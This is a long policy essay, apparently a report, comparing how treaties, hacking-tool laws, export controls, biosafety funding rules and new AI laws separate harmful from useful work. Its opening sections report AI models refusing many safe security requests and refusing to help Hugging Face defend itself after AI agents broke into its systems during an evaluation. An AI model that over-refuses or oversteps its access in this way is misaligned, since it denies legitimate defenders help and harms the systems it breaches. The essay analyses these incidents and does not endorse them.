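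Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the most safe requests, and it refused even more of them when given an ordinary reason, such as a lab assignment. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safer proofs of concept but only 76% of the riskier ones. The three open-weight models refused at most 10 of the 1,290 requests. Where answers could be checked automatically, these models succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks.

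Almost all the closed models' refusals came from filters the companies had added, so the results mostly measure company policy. The scoring also reflects a policy choice, because it counts refusing an exploit request as correct no matter who asks. A penetration tester with a signed contract would consider some of those refusals mistakes. The test is better evidence about proofs of concept, where the closed models were very bad at telling riskier requests from safer ones.

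### Judging requests by their content

A better rule would need to look at more than the stage of the work. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each request on five scales. Most of the team work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research. The scales are:

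- how much of an attack the answer would complete;
- how much harm that attack could do;
- how much expertise the answer contains;
- how much it would improve someone's defences;
- how often legitimate users ask for such things.

The ratings don't depend on users' stated motives, since a criminal can claim to be a security tester. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models gave different answers to two requests for identical actions only because the introductions differed.

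Looking at content can also separate requests that standard catalogues of attack techniques put in the same category. For example, two such requests ask how to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a piece of network equipment. The experts rated the Windows request as common and fairly low-risk, because administrators do this all the time, and the other as rarer and riskier. A company could then set a rule to allow the first and refuse the second.

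Linder and colleagues do not say where a company should draw the line, which depends on how much risk it will accept. They also have not shown that a classifier could assign the ratings reliably. They call the experts' estimates of legitimate frequency "highly subjective" and recommend replacing them with data. They consider how often legitimate users make a request, but suggest adding the frequency among malicious users later. Anderljung and Hazell's misuse-use trade-off requires both, because a request that is common among defenders may be even more common among attackers.

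This approach would probably make fewer mistakes than the crude rule in Saebo and colleagues' test, but it can't distinguish a tester from a thief when both send the same words.

### Vetted access for defenders

The remaining option is to find out who is asking. Linder and colleagues describe levels of access, from simple registration to a full identity check, with fewer refusals at each successive level. Anthropic already does something like this. It offered Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, and its Cyber Verification Program lets other security professionals apply for looser safeguards on some models. As of September, Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1 to that programme soon.

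Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Any business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it. The product applies the stronger model to one defensive job and does not let the customer direct it freely, so Anthropic needs to know less about the customer.

Vetting checks who is asking, which a content rule cannot do, but it works best for organisations that are large, well known and able to plan ahead. The June export controls showed that nationality can also restrict access. The government first approved Mythos 5's return for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for partners abroad. Yet a flaw in widely used software is just as dangerous in Brazil or Kenya, and the volunteer who has to fix it may live there.

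Emergencies are another difficulty. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues recount that leading models then refused to help with critical parts of Hugging Face's defence, and the company switched to open-weight models. A company under attack can't wait for someone to process an application, so it would need approval beforehand.

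### The case against restriction

The Hugging Face incident illustrates what opponents of restriction fear. The defenders obeyed the rules and got less help, while a criminal could have used an open-weight model that refuses almost nothing. If that model is good enough for the attack, restricting other models only hurts defenders.

The opponents have some historical support. Fuzzers are programs that feed huge amounts of random input to software to try to make it crash. When they were first used on a large scale, people worried that they would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues say that they did, but today fuzzers are essential to defence. Security specialists have also long held that publishing flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix.

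The reply is that timing matters. In April, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found for Anthropic were still unpatched. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and woken up to working exploits. If everybody had received the model on the same day, attackers could have started at once, while defenders would have had to write, test and distribute each patch. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short run if companies release such models carelessly.

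This argument justifies giving defenders a head start, but only in skills that attackers cannot get elsewhere. The case for restricting Mythos Preview was strong in April, when no public model could match it at exploitation, but there was very little reason to block what every available model could do, as in the Amazon episode. Anthropic's rule about vulnerabilities that other models can't easily find follows the same logic, and the company will have to keep loosening it as open-weight models improve.

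A head start also requires very little from research policy. Anthropic gave the partners access to Mythos Preview in April, and two months later it sold everyone else a newer model of similar ability, with classifiers added. If Carlini and colleagues are right about where the skill came from, preventing it at the research stage would have meant holding back general progress in programming, including the progress that made the model better at repairs.

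## Older bans on weapons, hacking tools and hazardous research

Lawmakers were trying to separate harmful work from useful work decades before AI companies began sorting their customers' requests. Some laws ban a purpose, others list particular items, and others depend on what a tool's maker designed it to do. Governments have also classified research by deciding which experiments not to fund. All of these rules have led to mistakes, and lawmakers have tried to correct most of them.

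### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins according to the purpose they are held for, and does not list specific germs. Its first article forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (quoted in full in Pearson (2002), *Relevant Scientific and Technological Developments for the First CWC Review Conference*). Under this rule, known as the general-purpose criterion, a laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs. The reference to quantities gives outsiders something to check, because a vaccine laboratory would find it hard to justify a very large stock of the microbe.

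The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works in much the same way. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone. They also include riot control, although Article I forbids states to use riot-control agents as a method of warfare. The treaty therefore allows police to fire a canister of tear gas at a crowd but forbids an army to fire the same canister into an enemy trench.

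Perry Robinson gives two reasons for this approach in *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, written for a British parliamentary committee in about 2000. First, many chemicals are useful in peacetime as well as in war, so the negotiators could ban only certain uses of them. Second, a treaty that only listed substances would have become obsolete as scientists discovered new ones.

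So far, neither treaty's basic ban has become obsolete. Pearson follows the biological treaty through its review conferences. In 1980 the members declared that Article I had been comprehensive enough to cover recent science. Without having to change the article, they confirmed in 1986 that it covered artificially created agents, in 1991 altered ones, and in 1996 the components of agents and any application of genome studies. At a workshop in Prague in 2001, experts tried adding neuroscience, bioinformatics and other fields to the conferences' standard wording, then realised that the list would keep growing and preferred the phrase "life sciences". NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. A pathogen designed with AI is still a biological agent, and the treaty bans it if a state holds it with hostile intent.

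The drawback is that outsiders have to establish intent, and NTI points out that states can also disagree about when an agent counts as a weapon. After signing the treaty, the Soviet Union built a huge secret weapons programme, part of it inside a nominally civilian organisation. Perry Robinson writes that persuasive evidence of Soviet violations was accumulating by the mid-1980s, but the treaty had no inspectors, only procedures for consultation and complaint.

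An innocent state may also be unable to clear itself. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of attacking its crops with thrips, a plant-eating insect. The treaty's members held formal consultations but could not reach a definite conclusion, though Cuba said it was satisfied.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only treaty that Vaynman and Volpe found in their "dead zone". Its members agreed in 1994 to negotiate an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A newer working group has compliance and verification on its agenda (CBW Events, 2026). The group agreed some text in Geneva in August but had little time left to complete its tasks (CBW Events, *Some progress in clusters*, 2026).

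A similar rule for AI would not go out of date either, but it would be even harder to verify, because the developer of a harmful model has no stockpile of material to account for.

### Lists of chemicals

The negotiators of the chemical treaty made inspection easier by adding lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors can routinely visit. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute, describes the schedules as a supplement to the treaty's intent-based definition of a chemical weapon. They do not determine what is legal, since a chemical on no list is still a weapon if someone holds it to poison people.

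| Schedule | Chemicals | Example of a peaceful use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past weapons and similar chemicals, with little or no peaceful use | Nitrogen mustard, for some cancers | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective work only; at most one tonne per state |
| 2 | Significant risk, but industry does not make them in bulk | An ingredient of some inks | Declarations and inspections above set amounts |
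| 3 | Some risk, and industry makes them in bulk | Phosgene, for plastics | Declarations and inspections of larger producers |

Schedule 1 is the closest thing in the treaty to a list of single-purpose substances, but even these have legitimate uses. Doctors have treated lymphomas with a nitrogen mustard since the 1940s, and armies need small amounts of nerve agent to test their masks and detectors. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 substances in total for such purposes.

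Another clause sets a threshold for peaceful use. Article II defines a chemical weapons production facility partly by the chemicals made there. The definition covers Schedule 1 chemicals and any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. The drafters therefore ignored peaceful uses below that amount. They also made an exception for inspected plants where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product and makes up no more than 3% of the total. An AI regulator could also set a threshold for legitimate use, but would need a different way to measure it, because a single copy of a model could serve every legitimate user in the country.

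The strictest schedule, Schedule 1, also includes saxitoxin, a natural poison that can build up in shellfish. Food-safety laboratories use traces of it to check their tests. The treaty originally required 30 days' notice before any Schedule 1 chemical crossed a border, which delayed supplies for shellfish testing. In 1999 the treaty's members dropped the waiting period for very small amounts of saxitoxin sent for medical or diagnostic purposes, though the sender's government must still give notice by the time of the transfer.

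The schedules' omissions were more serious. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. It was not on any schedule, and although the general-purpose criterion already made it a chemical weapon, governments did not routinely have to declare such agents and inspectors had no routine way of looking for them. Perry Robinson had warned nearly two decades earlier of an inspectorate "blind to chemicals not expressly on its control lists". The schedules then named 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals, and national authorities were responsible for everything else. Perry Robinson thought the British authority's efforts were unmatched elsewhere, yet even its annual report for 1998 did not expressly mention the general-purpose criterion.

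In November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichoks to Schedule 1, their first change to its lists. The change took more than a year and a half, but Novichok weapons were already banned while they were unlisted. A law that restricted AI only by listing models or capabilities would leave unlisted ones unrestricted until the list was updated.

### Judging a hacking tool by its design

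The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe cybercrime treaty opened for signature in 2001, restricts tools mainly according to their design. Article 6 requires members to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer, with the intent that someone use it for such an offence. The article does not cover authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

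The convention's official explanatory report records a long debate about the wording. The drafters considered covering only devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime, which would have been very close to a single-purpose test. They rejected this because they thought such a design would be too hard to prove in court and prosecutors could hardly ever use the rule. They also rejected covering every device and relying on intent alone. They settled on the word "primarily" as a compromise.

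Germany's version, section 202c of its criminal code, took effect in 2007. It covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer offences, and leaves out the word "primarily". This alarmed security professionals, because a thief and a company checking its own network may use the same scanner, and it was unclear how a judge would decide the scanner's purpose. Some German researchers took their tools offline. The head of a security firm, a university lecturer and a computer user filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

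In May 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because, properly read, the law did not threaten the people who had brought them. Section 202c covers a program only if someone wrote or altered it intending people to use it for these crimes, however well it would suit a criminal. The intention must also be visible from outside, for instance in the program itself or in how its maker sells and advertises it. Testers sometimes use genuine malicious software, but the court noted that the law separately requires the person to be preparing a crime, which a tester with the client's permission is not doing.

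Pitt's challenge was to find a value in a blueprint, and the court avoided it by letting judges look at more than the blueprint. On this reading, a seller who advertised an AI model on a criminal forum as a tool for break-ins would be easy to convict, but someone who published the same weights without comment would be much harder.

The reading also permits authors to know that criminals use their tools and not mind. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is stricter. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply an article believing that someone is likely to use it in a computer crime. Taken literally, that could cover almost anyone who releases a popular security tool, since they must expect a few criminals among thousands of users. Guidance softens this by having prosecutors consider whether a tool is on general sale through legitimate channels and widely used for lawful work. This protects an established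 company's product better than a new tool from an unknown researcher.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Export officials tried to define harmful software by its technical features, and security researchers soon worried that the definition covered their own work. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on common export controls for weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013, its 41 member states added a control on "intrusion software" after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

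To count as intrusion software, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The states controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

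Spyware fits this definition, but so do many of the exploits that security researchers write. The control on technology caused the most worry, because export law counts know-how as "technology". A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to explain to the company how an attacker could exploit it. Under American export law, explaining something to a foreign colleague in the next office can also count as an export.

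The US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the control in May 2015. It received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile, and agreed to rewrite the rules. That autumn Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. Such contests pay people to reveal flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

In December 2017 the Wassenaar states revised the control to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. This was the change that mattered most to researchers, and it added a purpose to a definition based on features. The states also narrowed the wording from operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which means directing it remotely, and excluded software that only delivers authorised updates. The United States put the controls into effect in 2022,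 with a broad exception for ordinary security work and stricter conditions for some foreign governments.

Export controls threatened the spyware companies less than the researchers, because they only require a seller to get permission. Israel is not a member of the arrangement but applies its lists, and the Israeli defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, spyware that several governments used against journalists. In 2021 the United States restricted trade with NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, because of how foreign governments had used its tools. A company's record is better evidence than the features of its code, but it is only available after the harm has happened.

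### Refusing to pay for hazardous biology

Weapons treaties and hacking laws mostly restrict things and acts. American funding rules for hazardous biology classify research projects, often before anyone has done the experiment, so they are the closest precedent for restricting AI research.

These rules began with lists. In 2012, after two laboratories produced bird-flu viruses that could spread between ferrets, the US government adopted a policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning work that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. A project needed special review if it involved one of 15 agents or toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment. Laboratories could check this easily, but the lists had gaps. In 2018 a Canadian team, funded by a company that hoped to develop a vaccine, published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may be extinct in nature.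 Horsepox was not on the American list, and the policy would not have covered a privately funded team in Canada anyway.

The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that a 2024 policy extended special review to more studies, though to fewer than an earlier proposal would have. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The core of the order's definition, quoted by the University of Maine, is research on a disease-causing agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The order also listed seven outcomes that would bring a project within the definition, such as making an agent resistant to a useful treatment. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public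 Health reports that several experts called the wording vague and too broad, and feared that it would stop low-risk studies with large potential benefits.

In June the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, carried out the order. It announced that it would end support for such work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support everywhere else (NIH, 2025).

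At least 22 of the more than 40 projects that NIH suspended were about tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on the disease. NIH had flagged twelve under the clause about resistance. Most of the 22 aimed to identify genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and others aimed to weaken the bacterium. The group also cites a Washington Post report that NIH's deputy director added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list that the agency's reviewers had considered safe.

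Treatment Action Group wants this research funded, so its account of the projects is not neutral. But its main argument is hard to dispute, because scientists who want to overcome drug resistance have to study how bacteria become resistant. The clause describes what happens to the microbe, not the purpose of the research, so a search for a better tuberculosis drug can look the same as an attempt to make the disease untreatable.

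The order allowed 120 days for a permanent policy. The government missed the deadline, and a former NIH contractor who had reviewed the drafts told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy appeared on 20 July 2026.

### The rules in force now

The United States Government (2026) describes the new policy as a shift from a "list-based approach" to a "risk-based approach". The policy applies to any biological agent. It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, which are nearly the same as the seven in the order. The ban includes work to recreate extinct agents or to create mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules. A project that only might lead to one of the outcomes can still get funding once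 an independent board has reviewed it and confirmed that it is not banned.

The government says that in some clear cases the benefits of the research "do not outweigh the potential risks", but it does not claim that the banned work is useless. In a footnote to the definition, it accepts that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures and says that this benefit should be weighed against the possible harm. Whether an experiment is banned therefore depends partly on how useful it is, so even with a prohibition, reviewers still have to weigh its benefits against the risk of misuse.

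Officials and scientists disagree about how clear the US policy on high-risk life sciences research is. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's emergency-preparedness office, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, said that the ways officials could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, says that shutting down the broad categories in the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safe facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds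 shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The penalties make vague definitions more harmful. Scientists must state in writing whether their own projects meet the definitions. If ongoing work may have become the banned kind, they must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. A cautious scientist will probably avoid some projects that the government would have allowed, and those projects won't appear in any official count.

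The policy fixes some of what went wrong in 2025. Funding agencies must send borderline proposals to the independent board, which should normally answer within 90 days, or 30 in an urgent case. The policy also explains what it means by serious consequences, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Much laboratory work on tuberculosis should fall short of that threshold, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it. But the 2025 order had a similar condition, and it did not protect the tuberculosis projects.

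The flagged projects did not restart when the policy came out. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says they remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180 days, so the guidance was due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

The rules still mostly don't cover private research. A university that takes federal money for biology has to report hazardous work that other funders support, but the ban covers only federal funding, and the government says that stopping that other work would need legislation. A company could still pay for something like the horsepox project. The ban on funding work in "countries of concern" is the only part of the policy that needs almost no scientific judgement, because it depends on where the researchers are and not on what they are studying.

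Most work on biological design tools is exempt as well. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new forms of biological agents, unless a country or institution of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make such a design in the laboratory. Meanwhile, an interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology.

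There is a good case for this boundary, because a planned experiment is easier to judge than a model with many possible uses, and the exemption spares nearly all the useful work on models. The boundary's weakness is that a developer can publish a model, and the people who then try to make what it designs may never apply for a federal grant.

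## Laws aimed at harmful AI tools

Lawmakers have also begun to write rules for AI itself. These range in scope from a rule that covers only tools made to produce images of child sexual abuse to a bill in the US Congress that might outlaw the leading general-purpose models already in use.

### Tools made to produce abuse images

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA means child sexual abuse). The term covers any program, electronic information or service "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the official text lists this offence as not yet in force, so it is untested.

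British law already prohibited child sexual abuse images, including those made with AI, but not the specialised models that produce them. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims. The charity identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before.

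These models are probably the closest thing to a single-purpose AI tool. The original image model can draw landscapes and book covers, and its developer may never have intended it for anything harmful. The extra training has no purpose except to produce abuse images, and buyers want the specialised model only because it can produce them. It may still be able to draw a landscape, but that isn't a substantial use, because anyone who wants a landscape can use the original.

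The offence therefore covers the adapted model but not the general one. It also does not ban fine-tuning itself, the method of adaptation, which Fergus used to recognise British wildlife. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act has no general exemption for developers, but its definition excludes a model that nobody made or adapted for this use. People who possess or supply a generator also have a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect.

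None of this identifies any research that can only do harm. An offender who fine-tunes a model for this purpose uses a technique that others developed for ordinary reasons, and has probably discovered nothing new.

### Exceptions for investigators and testers

Even this offence needs exceptions. A detective may have to keep a seized model as evidence, and a specialist may have to run it to learn how to recognise its output. The Act provides defences for people preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for the communications regulator, Ofcom, when doing its online safety work.

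A company may want to know whether its ordinary image model can produce abuse images, but producing one is a crime even if the aim is to fix the model. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. It covers tests of whether someone made a tool to produce such images, as well as tests of whether an ordinary model could be used to produce them. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects no one until ministers make the regulations and authorise particular testers, possibly with conditions and fees.

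The harmful-only test works for abuse-image generators because they have few legitimate users, and the government can name most of them in advance. The same is true of ransomware and practice swindlers, but abuse-image generators have even fewer legitimate users.

### Nudification apps

Nudification apps, such as DeepNude, make clothed people in photographs appear naked. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of a person. Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker made or supplied the tool for that use, but they don't have to prove what the maker actually intended. The maker has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using it without the consent of the person shown.

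The European Union's ban covers both nudification and child abuse images. It is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Euronews (2026) reports that national authorities can withdraw unsafe products from the market, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

| | UK: abuse-image tools | UK: nudification tools | EU: both kinds |
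|---|---|---|---|
| Banned conduct | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying | Making, adapting or supplying | Selling, putting into service or using |
| Test of purpose | Made or adapted for this use | A reasonable person's view | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Status in early December 2026 | Listed as not in force | In force since 29 June | In force since 2 December |

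A company breaks the EU rule if it sells a system for making these images. The second half of the test also covers general-purpose models if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get them without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation mentions safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering both requests and results.

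The EU had a recent reason to ban more than apps sold for nudification. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reports that the agreement followed worldwide outrage over nude images the chatbot Grok had made of people without their consent. Grok also writes code and answers questions, so a ban limited to systems intended for nudification might not have covered it.

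The regulation still does not restrict research on image models. According to its preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities of AI systems" to make or alter images. A company may build a model that can produce these images, but may not put it on the market without safeguards. The ban therefore applies to deployment, like the rules that the persuasion trials supported.

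Legislators also had to protect some good uses of nearly the same ability. The EU ban allows realistic images of a person's naked body with that person's explicit consent, and the preamble mentions clothes try-on programs, anatomical simulations and mammograms. Doctors may also use such a system to treat a patient who cannot consent, for example in an emergency. Nobody could tell from the image alone whether the person had agreed to it. A company that intends its product to make intimate images is supposed to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

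Open-weight models will be the hardest cases. In April, before negotiators had settled the text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the effects of automated systems, warned that the ban might go too far for open-source AI and argued that developers who take suitable precautions should not be liable when other people misuse their systems or break the safeguards. The final regulation is partly in line with this position. Under it, a developer's duty to fix problems depends on how the system was released, but safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them without major technical changes. A developer who publishes weights can't repair copies already downloaded, and regulators have not yet said how much modification counts as "significant". The official guidelines on the AI Act's bans date from February 2025 and do not cover the new ones, according to Latvijas Banka,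 the Latvian central bank.

British testers have less explicit protection when they work on nudification. Ministers can create a testing defence for the offence of making a fake intimate image of an adult, but not for the offence of making or supplying the tool. This doesn't affect a tester who only runs somebody else's app, because possessing one is not an offence. However, a researcher who modifies an ordinary model to find out how easily it becomes a nudification tool might have to rely on having taken all reasonable steps to prevent its misuse. In the EU, the preamble expressly allows testing under the ban on child abuse material, if national law also allows it. For the other ban, testers could use pictures of consenting adults or of people who do not exist.

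In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires websites to remove them, but it doesn't ban the tools used to make them. Some states restrict the tools themselves. In 2025 Tennessee made it a crime to possess, distribute or produce technology specifically designed to create AI-generated child abuse images. A California law that took effect in January 2026 targets services whose primary purpose is to make deepfake pornography, along with companies that knowingly help keep them running. California's wording resembles the "primarily designed" test in the law on hacking tools and would be hard to apply to a general chatbot.

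There has been some enforcement, although it began under older laws. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites, relying partly on California's law against unfair business practices. By the middle of 2025, ten of the sites had shut down or become unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay a penalty and stay out of the business. The sites' advertising made their purpose easy to prove. The case is weaker evidence that enforcement stops people from using the technology, since a site can reopen under another name or serve customers elsewhere. DeepNude's creator withdrew the app within days of its becoming widely known in 2019, but copies kept circulating.

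### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. It has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by making them appreciably less able to reach an informed decision.
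3. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. It causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers any AI system that meets these conditions, including a general chatbot, whether or not it has other uses. A chatbot that tricks pensioners out of their savings would meet all four, but the bank's practice swindler would not, as long as it harmed nobody. A shopping assistant that recommends a kettle without disclosing its sponsorship might meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth, because buying the wrong kettle is not usually a significant harm. Consumer law might still forbid the concealment. A campaign that argues honestly for a tax would fail the first condition, even if it changed many votes.

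The words "or the effect" mean that the Act can apply to a company that never meant to distort anybody's behaviour, and the preamble adds that nobody need have intended the harm. This matters for AI because a model can pick up manipulative habits in training that its developer did not plan. However, the effect may be difficult to prove. As in Akbulut and colleagues' trials, it would be hard to show that a particular person had yielded to manipulation and not to the arguments that came with it. A regulator can avoid some of this difficulty by relying on the company's aim instead, if it can obtain internal documents or the model's instructions.

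The ban does not restrict persuasion research. The AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system before it reaches the market (copy marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). This exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but a separate one covers systems built solely for scientific research. A company could therefore develop a highly manipulative model and break the ban only when it released or used it.

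No fine under the manipulation ban is publicly known, so the meaning of its key terms, such as "appreciably" and "significant", is still largely untested.

### The US control on imagery software

The US Commerce Department took a different approach in January 2020, when it put an export control on one kind of AI software. In 2018 Congress had told the department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" important to national security. The department first asked for comments on broad categories, including neural networks, computer vision and speech processing. Technology companies and universities objected that these covered a great deal of ordinary work, and the control that followed was much narrower.

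It applied to software specially designed to train a deep neural network to analyse satellite and aerial images automatically. To fall under the control, the software also had to do all of the following:

- let the user pick out examples of an object through a graphical interface;
- adjust the examples to a standard size, colour and rotation;
- train the network on examples that contain the object and examples that do not;
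- use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The control did not cover programs that lacked even one of these features. It also did not cover software that anyone could freely download, because American export rules generally do not apply to published software. The public versions of YOLO and most academic work on object detection were therefore exempt.

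Even so, nothing in the definition is specific to weapons. The department's examples of objects were vehicles and houses. The same software could help an army find missile launchers or an aid agency count damaged homes after an earthquake. The user chooses the object after the sale, so the exporter may not know what it will be.

The narrow wording is evidence that a military capability in AI is hard to isolate. The department could legally have controlled a whole field if national security required it, but it chose to control one sequence of steps in one kind of program. Officials apparently could not find a broader category, short of all computer vision, that would cover the military uses without covering too many civilian ones. The wording may have other explanations. Companies lobbied against broad controls, and the department may have wanted to start with something that other countries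 would agree to. The control was temporary, and the department extended it in 2021 and 2022 while it sought such an agreement.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the licence requirement worked. American law keeps most information about export licences confidential, and there is no well-known case in which the department refused a licence for this software or punished anyone for exporting it without one. An army that could not buy the program could also have built something similar from published methods.

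### Export controls on general models

Five years later, the department tried to control general models directly. Its "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 put the first export control on model weights. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, which would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The department was worried about military uses, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but the rule used computing power as a stand-in for danger, regardless of how capable a model was in these areas. Gupta and Reddie criticise this practice.

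The rule also exempted open-weight models of any size. This made some sense, because a licence can't stop the export of something anyone can download. But it meant the control applied only to models whose developers could still monitor customers and refuse requests. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries received an exception for many transfers.

The rule was never tested in practice. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Commerce Department officials said the rule would have held back innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

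The US directive of June 2026 had much more effect, though it covered far less. It was an export control that restricted only foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, not a general rule for the most capable models. It led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone, but it did not ban them or forbid Anthropic to develop better ones.

A control based on nationality can look narrow and still remove all of a model's good uses. An American programmer fixing a payroll system lost the same tool as a foreign hacker. The government may have had unpublished information, but if weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic reported, the measure blocked a lot of good use for the harm it prevented. The measure did show that a government can act against a hosted model within days, which would not have been possible if Anthropic had published the weights.

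### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

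The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

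A separate part of the bill restricts what it calls precursors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), by Del Schlangen, quotes the bill's definition of a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

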